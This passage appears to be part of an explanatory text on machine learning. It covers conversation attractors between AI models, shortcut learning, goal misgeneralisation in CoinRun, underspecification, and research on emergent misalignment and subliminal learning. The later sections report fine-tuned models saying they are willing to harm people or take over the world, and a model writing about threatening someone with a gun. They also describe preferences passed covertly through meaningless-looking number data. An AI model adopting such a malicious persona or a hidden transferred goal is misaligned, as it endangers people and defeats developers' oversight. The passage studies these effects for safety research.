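Anthropic found no spiritual bliss in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. The conditions were the same for every model, so the theme must depend on the model. In all the endings, the conversation stops making progress. Anthropic saw some pairs invent a small task, drop it within a few turns, and then try to finish or drift into repetition. Mythos Preview's endings suggest that the experiment causes part of the repetition, because two polite speakers who can't leave will keep saying goodbye.

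Spiritual bliss also occurs in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of six models from six developers, and several of the models converged on spiritual bliss, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding, but Anthropic classified how a conversation ended, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues tracked the phases it went through.

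They also tested how safely the models responded after these conversations. The models gave the most aligned responses overall after conversations that had reached spiritual bliss, so the course of a conversation may affect how a model answers later questions on other subjects.

Informal tests in 2026 found quite different behaviour in some other models. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to start designing systems and procedures, even when the opening message told them to talk about climbing. Instructing them not to do this seemed to delay the behaviour, and in one conversation it had returned by turn 22. This comes close to testing whether conversations return to the same behaviour after a disturbance, but it involved very few conversations.

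People also use the word "attractor" for results that don't come from conversations between models. In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026), DeepSeek V3 read 1,000 long conversations from a public collection and was asked after each one which part felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters, and a simple statistical model could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well, with an agreement score of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But DeepSeek V3 answered only once per conversation, so the experiment couldn't show its answers settling over time. One reader also pointed out that the clusters might disappear if the question were worded differently.

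### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, varied the starting point more systematically. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. They gave one side a viewpoint in favour and the other a viewpoint against, and opened each debate with a neutral message. The two sides were either copies of one model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Seven models took part in these debates, and an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in 10-turn self-play.

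To compare the replies, Ko and Geiping used a separate program to turn each one into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They then subtracted the average for each topic. Each reply is then a point in a 384-dimensional space, and the last reply is the endpoint of the debate. In self-play, the models' replies started in the same region and gradually moved apart.

Ko and Geiping measured how far apart they ended up with a basin-separation score:

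S = D / W

W is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and their centre. D is the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the closest other model. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Because every score is above 1, Ko and Geiping conclude that every model has its own region.

However, this score can never be below 1. Suppose two models have the same endpoints, at 0 and 2 on a line. The centre is 1, and each endpoint is 1 away from it, so W is 1. The four distances between one model's endpoints and the other's are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and their squares average 2, so the score is 2 even though the models are indistinguishable. Four of the eight models scored below 2: Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus. For each of these, the closest other model's endpoints were nearer, on average, to the centre of the model's region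 than its own endpoints were. Gemini Flash has a clearly separate region, but the score doesn't show that all eight models do.

Another statistic measures how well the endpoints group by model, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.066, which is weak but more than chance would produce. The score for grouping by topic was slightly negative, but subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the differences between topics.

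An attractor should also bring different starting points together, so a model's replies on different topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, should be closer together at the end of a debate than at the beginning. The spread of replies fell by 13% to 40% for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but grew for the other five models. Ko and Geiping interpret this as a sign that the attractors are broad regions instead of single points. The debates were also still drifting away from their original topics after 20 turns, so they may have been too short to show where they would settle.

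Three checks support the finding that the models differ in where they end up. The models still moved apart when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned positions did not cause the differences. Ko and Geiping also repeated some debates with three random seeds, which change the random choices of words, and the debates ended in similar regions each time. The overall pattern was also similar when they used a different program to turn the texts into numbers. These checks did not test whether a debate recovers after being pushed off course.

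### How models pull each other

Mixed pairs are the closest thing to a disturbance in this study, although the partner keeps influencing the model until the end. Suppose two models' endpoints in self-play are 10 units apart. When they debate each other, the first ends up 2 units closer to the second's usual endpoint, and the second ends up 5 units closer to the first's. Dividing these shifts by the original gap gives pulls of 0.2 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 units to 3.

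In the actual debates, the gap shrank by an average of 24% across 17 pairs. The largest reduction was 68%, between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart than in self-play. Often one model in a pair influenced the other more than it was influenced itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, with an average pull of 0.27, and Nemotron's average was 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest figure, 0.67, but it took part in only one mixed pair, which is too little evidence to call it unusually easy to influence.

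Some of this movement may be due to chance. Endpoints vary from run to run. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, another run would probably end closer even if the partner had no influence.

Changes in style are separate evidence that models influence each other. Ko and Geiping had models debate set topics, and another language model scored each reply for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for comments on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for the next model, and its partners made more of these comments than they did in self-play. Flattery spread the same way from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. Anthropic's tests also found that Haiku 4.5 tends to talk about the conversation, even though they used free conversations rather than debates.

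### Why would conversations settle?

Small biases may grow as the models respond to each other. According to Ko and Geiping, the writer Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that each copy of Claude returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If each reply were 10% more enthusiastic than the last, enthusiasm would double in about seven turns and be 17 times as high after 30. It would eventually reach a limit, when replies contained only praise and gratitude, and the conversation would stay there.

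Amplification fits the gradual change from philosophy to gratitude to spiritual language, and it fits that conversations ending after seven turns usually didn't get that far. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when the models weren't assigned a side, their opinions levelled off instead of becoming more and more extreme. Amplification also doesn't explain why the theme is consciousness for one model and system design for another.

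A second proposal is that the attractors come from the persona, the helpful assistant character that developers train a model to play. Ko and Geiping summarise an argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) that training never fully defines this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text and from the assistant behaviour it has learned. Without a human to respond to, the model may fall back on the behaviour that training reinforced most. The differences between Claude generations fit this proposal, since the experiment stayed the same while the models changed. They don't prove it, because successive models usually differ in pre-training data as well as later training.

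The third proposal is that the models return to expectations they acquired from text. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes a theorem about chains of learners that supports this idea. Suppose cooks pass on a cake recipe that uses either butter or oil. Each cook believes in advance that 80% of such cakes use butter, and each written copy names the wrong ingredient 10% of the time. A cook who reads "oil" should think there is a 31% chance that the recipe really uses butter:

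(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

A cook who reads "butter" should be 97% sure that butter is correct. Suppose each cook chooses an ingredient in proportion to how sure they are of it, then writes the next copy. If the first recipe used oil, the chance of butter is 37% after one copy, 57% after two and 68% after three. As the copying continues, the first recipe's influence fades and the chance approaches 80%, which is how likely the cooks thought butter was before they read any recipe.

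*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that other researchers have extended the theorem to language models, assuming that a model combines its existing expectations with its input as the cooks do. Paraphrasing resembles the recipe chain because each round passes on only the latest text. Different models shared the same cycles, which is consistent with their having learned their expectations from similar texts. Conversations resemble the chain less, because the opening message normally stays in view and can keep influencing the replies. The paper's own experiments used models retrained on their own output, not models in conversation.

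Shared expectations could also explain why models from several developers reach spiritual bliss. But models released after May 2025 may have been trained on descriptions of Claude's behaviour, so we can't treat their results as fully independent.

The three proposals are compatible. Expectations from text and the trained persona could determine which theme a conversation moves towards, while amplification could determine how quickly it gets there. Researchers could separate the effects of text and persona by running the same conversations with a model before and after its assistant training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made this comparison with a questionnaire rather than conversations. Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive after assistant training than before, so the training did not create a generally blissful outlook, at least in that model.

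## Why do networks also learn regularities their trainers did not want?

Anthropic did not set out to train spiritual bliss into Claude. Other kinds of networks also learn things nobody intended, because the loss measures only how well their outputs match the correct answers. A network can lower its loss by using any regularity that predicts those answers, whether or not its trainers meant it to.

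*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small fully connected network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features predicted the labels: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the labels. Most people would have used shape, but nothing in the training images favoured it over the others.

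The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment, researchers discovered that rats were finding their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although the rats had seemed to be telling apart colours that they should hardly have been able to see.

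### An easy cue and an intended one

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The input x₁ is 3 for grass and −3 for sand, and the input x₂ is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The ground has larger values because it fills more of the picture. The correct output is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and we read any positive output as "cow".

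Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.05. For the first cow, the output is 0 and the error is 1, so the delta rule raises the ground weight by 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 0.15 and the shape weight by 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05. A camel on sand would change the weights in the same way, because its inputs and its error both have the opposite sign. The output for a cow on grass is now 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so the error has halved. It halves again at every step, and the ground weight approaches 0.3 and the shape weight 0.1.

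| Picture | Ground's contribution | Shape's contribution | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | cow |
| Camel on sand | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | camel |
| Cow on sand | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | camel |
| Camel on grass | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | cow |

Weights of 0 for the ground and 1 for the shape would have fitted the training photographs equally well. But the ground weight grew three times as fast, and the error disappeared before the shape weight had grown much. The effect resembles blocking, except that neither cue was trained before the other.

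*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same process in larger networks. When a network learns one feature quickly, the examples with that feature soon produce almost no error, which leaves too little gradient for learning other features. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units sorted points on a plane into two classes. When the classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. After a small shift made horizontal position enough to separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

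The last two rows of the table show two kinds of error. The network labels a cow as a camel because it is too sensitive to the ground, and it labels a camel as a cow because it is not sensitive enough to the animal.

### The dispute about texture

Texture, an object's surface pattern, can be a shortcut like the grass. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made 1,280 images combining one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories.

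Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with only 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. Small details were often enough for the original task. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct class in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. So the architecture could learn to use shape, but classifying the original photographs had not required it.

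Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the mixed images also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. A conflict between two cues also shows only which one the network follows, not how well it would do with just one of them.

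Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They reduced texture by smoothing the image while preserving most of its edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling nine squares destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts of the object intact, while shuffling 36 breaks up the parts too. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

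| | Texture reduced | Colour removed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. But by their own measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture, so the network might do worse than 80% with no texture at all. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which may cause some of the drop.

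The two results are compatible, because a network can answer "elephant" when a cat has an elephant's skin and still recognise an ordinary cat whose fur is blurred. Both studies found that the standard network relied on small-scale patterns more than people do. The newer study mainly undermines the idea that convolutional networks favour texture by nature, since better training of the same architecture raised the figure for 36 squares from 28% to 62%. Texture mattered more for aerial and satellite images than for everyday photographs, and colour mattered more for medical images.

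### Different inputs, same output

We can construct an exact case of the second kind of error in the cow example. If the grass is a little greener, so that x₁ is 3.67, a camel standing on it produces an output of 0.3 × 3.67 − 0.1 = 1.0. A cow on ordinary grass produces the same output, so the network doesn't distinguish between two pictures that nobody would confuse.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced such pairs for image networks. They built a network that can run backwards, from its last layer to the image, because no layer discards any information. The last layer contains a score for each class and many other numbers that do not affect the answer. They combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly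 the same 1,000 scores as the first. They found the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet by using gradient descent to alter its input.

To find out how networks learn unwanted regularities, researchers added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the digit. A ResNet made no errors in training, but it misclassified 74% of test images without the pixel, compared with the 90% expected from guessing. In a second version, the background texture indicated the digit during training. When the researchers then paired digits and backgrounds at random, the error rate was 88%, because the network had become largely invariant to the digits themselves.

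Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual loss for classification, the negative logarithm that language models also use, because it doesn't reward a network for using more cues once one is enough. They added a second classifier, trained to identify the digit from the numbers that the first one didn't use, and trained the network to make this impossible. The information about the digit then had to go into the scores. For the reversible network, this reduced the error on images without the pixel from 57% to 35%, and on images with random backgrounds from 74% to 60%.

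Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Developers sometimes train a network to give the same answer to every image within a small distance of a training image, so that tiny alterations can't change its answer. But some of those nearby images may belong to another class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to alterations that change the correct answer but not the network's.

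### Metamers

Two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same colour. Vision scientists call such indistinguishable stimuli metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a layer's activations for a natural image, then kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to change random noise until it produced almost the same activations. They counted the result as a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and the network put it in the same class as the original.

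If a network's invariances matched ours, people should recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks with two groups of 22 and 21 people, who chose among 16 categories for each image. People recognised many metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance (about 6%) for metamers made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Recognition fell similarly for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, when 20 people tried to identify the words.

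Texture doesn't explain the result, because networks trained on the repainted photographs had metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Human labels don't explain it either, since self-supervised networks had the same problem. Training against small malicious alterations did make the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. This is compatible with Jacobsen's result, because Jacobsen searched for errors close to real images, while Feather and colleagues started from noise, and a network can improve in one region while getting worse in the other.

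The metamers show that two systems can agree on which photographs contain a dog while ignoring very different things. They don't measure how often a network will fail on ordinary photographs, because networks are rarely given images like these in practice.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can affect what an agent (a network that chooses actions) tries to reach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training.

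Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one the reward specified. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, where the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward was correct, since running past the coin earned nothing.

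An agent can run into a coin by accident, so collecting coins does not prove that it is aiming for them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at surviving.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it went through and kept running. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. So one training run had produced two substitutes for the coin in the same agent, running right in its behavior and reaching the wall in its reward estimates.

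When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect coins placed elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position during training within larger and larger regions around the corner. This helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

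In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may be easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

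### Sentence patterns in language models

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar shortcut in language models. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts, such as which country a city is in or what kind of music an artist plays. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Each sentence linked two things without specifying how they were related, so a sentence about Paris and France contained no word such as "located".

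When a fact appeared in its usual pattern, the versions of the model trained to follow instructions completed it correctly 90% to 94% of the time. When the same fact appeared in the pattern of another type, accuracy fell to between 40% and 56%. The drop was no smaller for the largest model, with 13 billion weights, than for the smallest, with one billion.

Replacing key words with their opposites hardly affected the answers as long as the pattern stayed the same. The 13-billion-weight model gave the trained answer 93% of the time whether synonyms or antonyms replaced the key words. But random words in the same pattern reduced this to 13%, so the pattern was not enough by itself.

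The researchers deliberately tied each type of fact to one pattern, so this experiment shows that models can learn the shortcut, but not how often they do. Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned. On the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, they sorted the prompts by whether a model had answered correctly with the original template, then replaced words with synonyms. After the replacement, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on the templates it had got right and 48% on the others, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

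These gaps are weaker evidence. If a template makes an example difficult, a version with synonyms will probably be difficult too, so sorting the prompts this way would produce a gap even without the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these templates, and they did not test reasoning models.

### Are the data to blame?

Faults in the data seem to explain part of this. If every cow stands on grass, no learner can discover from the photographs alone that the grass doesn't matter. The coin experiment supports this, since changing 2% of the levels greatly improved the result while the learning method stayed the same. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that the more closely a shortcut matches the correct labels, the more available it is to the network.

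But a network can still favour a shortcut when the data contain exceptions. Suppose two photographs in every hundred show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and each training step uses the average over all the photographs. Only the shape predicts every answer, so the weights eventually approach 0 for the ground and 1 for the shape. The network classifies the ordinary photographs correctly after a single step, but it needs about 160 steps to recognise a cow on sand, and about 1,600 if there are a tenth as many exceptions.

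A larger network may never learn the feature that predicts every answer, because it can rely on a shortcut and memorise the exceptions instead. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studied a task where one feature predicted every answer and a shortcut predicted only most of them. The trained network used the shortcut wherever it worked and memorised the remaining examples, which left almost no loss but did not help with new exceptions. The paper traces this to the training method, which favours weights that separate the classes by the widest margin for their size. If the shortcut has large values, small weights can be enough to give it a wide margin.

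*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. In its experiments, networks sometimes relied on a more available cue over a more predictive one. Its theory predicts this bias for networks with one layer of non-linear hidden units but not for linear networks, so different networks can learn different rules from the same data.

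The earlier cases also show that the learner influences what is learned. Jacobsen and colleagues reduced errors by changing the loss without changing the data. Geirhos and colleagues say that the design of a convolutional network prevented it from using the location of the stars and moons. Feather and colleagues found that other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did. Networks trained on the same task should recognise one another's metamers if the task alone determined what they ignore.

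The data determine which shortcuts are available, and the architecture, loss and optimiser affect which ones a network learns. Changing the data can still be the most practical remedy, but developers first have to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position because they had placed the coin themselves, whereas a hospital may not notice a metal token in its X-rays. More data of the same kind may not help, since most cows in a larger collection of photos will still be standing on grass.

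Training on many different shortcuts might help models avoid ones nobody has noticed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns and tested 15 models that answer questions about images. Even the best models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made models better at handling patterns missing from the fine-tuning data but lowered their overall performance.

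## Can a network's behaviour be predicted from how it was trained?

Developers can test a network on only a small share of the inputs it will receive. An invariance lets them conclude more from each test. If a force field is exactly invariant to the order of its atoms, one calculation for an atom with 30 neighbours gives the answer for all 30! orderings of those neighbours. An attractor lets them predict an end state without following the path to it. For example, repeatedly applying the rule f(x) = ½x + 1 to any starting number gives values that approach 2.

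Both predictions can fail if the developer has assumed the invariance or the basin without testing it. The smoke-detector network trained only on fires that set off both detectors would sound the alarm for a kitchen fire but not for a hall fire. In the four-unit Hopfield network, six of the 16 states can lead to either attractor. We can check all 16 by hand, but a conversation has too many possible openings to check each one. A learned invariance also needs testing on the kinds of input where people will rely on it.

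### Same training, different networks

The smoke-detector network's response to a hall fire depended on its starting weights, so the data, architecture and loss were not enough to predict it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. These networks may behave differently on other inputs.

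One example is a simple epidemic model with two adjustable numbers. β is how many people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so we can work out this difference from the early records, but not β or D separately.

| | β | D | Early growth per day | Largest share infected at once |
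|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, long infection | 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| Fast, short infection | 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Both rows fit the first weeks equally well. The last column uses the standard formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which depends on the product of the two numbers instead of the difference. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, fits to the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which fit gradient descent found.

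The same thing happens in image networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the other random choices in training. They then gave the networks stress tests, which use inputs altered in a way that matters in practice.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
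| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't predict which networks would do better on the stress tests. Pre-training on a much larger collection of images helped only partly. Among 30 versions of a larger network, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 on images with changed contrast.

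Language models vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 networks did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

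Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can use a shortcut to different extents, which shows that the data alone often don't determine how much a network will use it. A developer can train several networks to estimate the average behaviour and how much it varies, but has to run the stress tests on the network that will be released.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning examples can also fit more than one rule. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The data set had 6,000 requests, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

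Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depends on the questions. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general. The main control, a model fine-tuned on secure code, did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

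Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After fine-tuning on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while after fine-tuning on insecure code, it wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception. But only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Three others became misaligned with only one of the seeds. Someone who had first trained a small model on the insecure code would probably have concluded that the code was harmless.

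Misalignment also depended on the length of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after eight of 40 steps and showed no measurable misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment increased in most cases as the training loss fell. They also tried different learning rate schedules, but none gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same loss.

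Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce some of the same symptoms. In *Position* (2026), models were fine-tuned on unusual but non-malicious preferences, such as aesthetic ones, and between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used insecure code. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 41% of the time before fine-tuning, 45% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content caused the change. Harmful advice can have a much larger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

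The context of a question also affects how often the model gives misaligned answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained a code template, so a test with only everyday questions may underestimate the rate.

### Why would a narrow task change a model's character?

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment through personas. In this account, as described in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and later training favours a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then moves the model towards a malicious character, because the code fits that character better than it fits a competent assistant.

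This could take very few examples. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the speaker is a careful assistant and a 0.1% chance that it is a saboteur. The assistant writes insecure code without a warning 1% of the time, and the saboteur does so 50% of the time. After one such answer, the probability that the speaker is a saboteur is about 5%, and after two it is about 71%. Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule to the weights, but it can have a similar effect if one change in the activations makes all the examples more likely.

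The examples also fit the narrower rule of writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that networks reach the broad solution more easily than the narrow one, and that the broad solution is more stable. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training fitted both going for the coin and running right, and the agent learned to run right.

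Experiments on activations support the persona account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found activation patterns related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became stronger during harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model could raise its misalignment rate to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination.

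However, fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. The format of the training data therefore matters for prediction as well as its subject, and so does the method of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight model took on the misaligned persona when researchers trained a small set of added weights on insecure code, but not when they trained all its weights on the same data.

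*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as moving the model towards another character.

### A preference hidden in numbers

People who read the insecure code could see that something was wrong with it, but in a second experiment from 2025, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, the training data looked meaningless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said "cat" more often than it had before fine-tuning. Cloud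 and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

A network with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The input (1, 0) stands for a question about cats, and (1, 2) stands for a request for numbers. The teacher then acquires its preference, which raises its first weight to 1.2.

Given the request for numbers, the teacher now outputs 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the student outputs 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. We train the student to match the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 1, so the delta rule raises the student's weights by 0.1 and 0.2, to 0.3 and 0.6. This raises its output for the question about cats from 0.2 to 0.3, although we never trained it on that question.

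In this kind of network, the student either moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move at all. If a is the change in the teacher's weights and x is the training input, the student's weights change by η(a·x)x. The dot product of this change with a is η(a·x)², which is never negative.

The argument depends on the student and teacher starting with the same weights. If the student had started with weights of 0.2 and 1.4, it would have output 3 for the request for numbers. The error would have been −1, and training would have lowered its first weight to 0.1, away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher (summarised in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

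This theorem gives a condition under which transfer should happen, but transfer can happen when that condition isn't met. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small language models and counted the students that preferred the target animal more than every control student did.

| Pythia teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
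| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |

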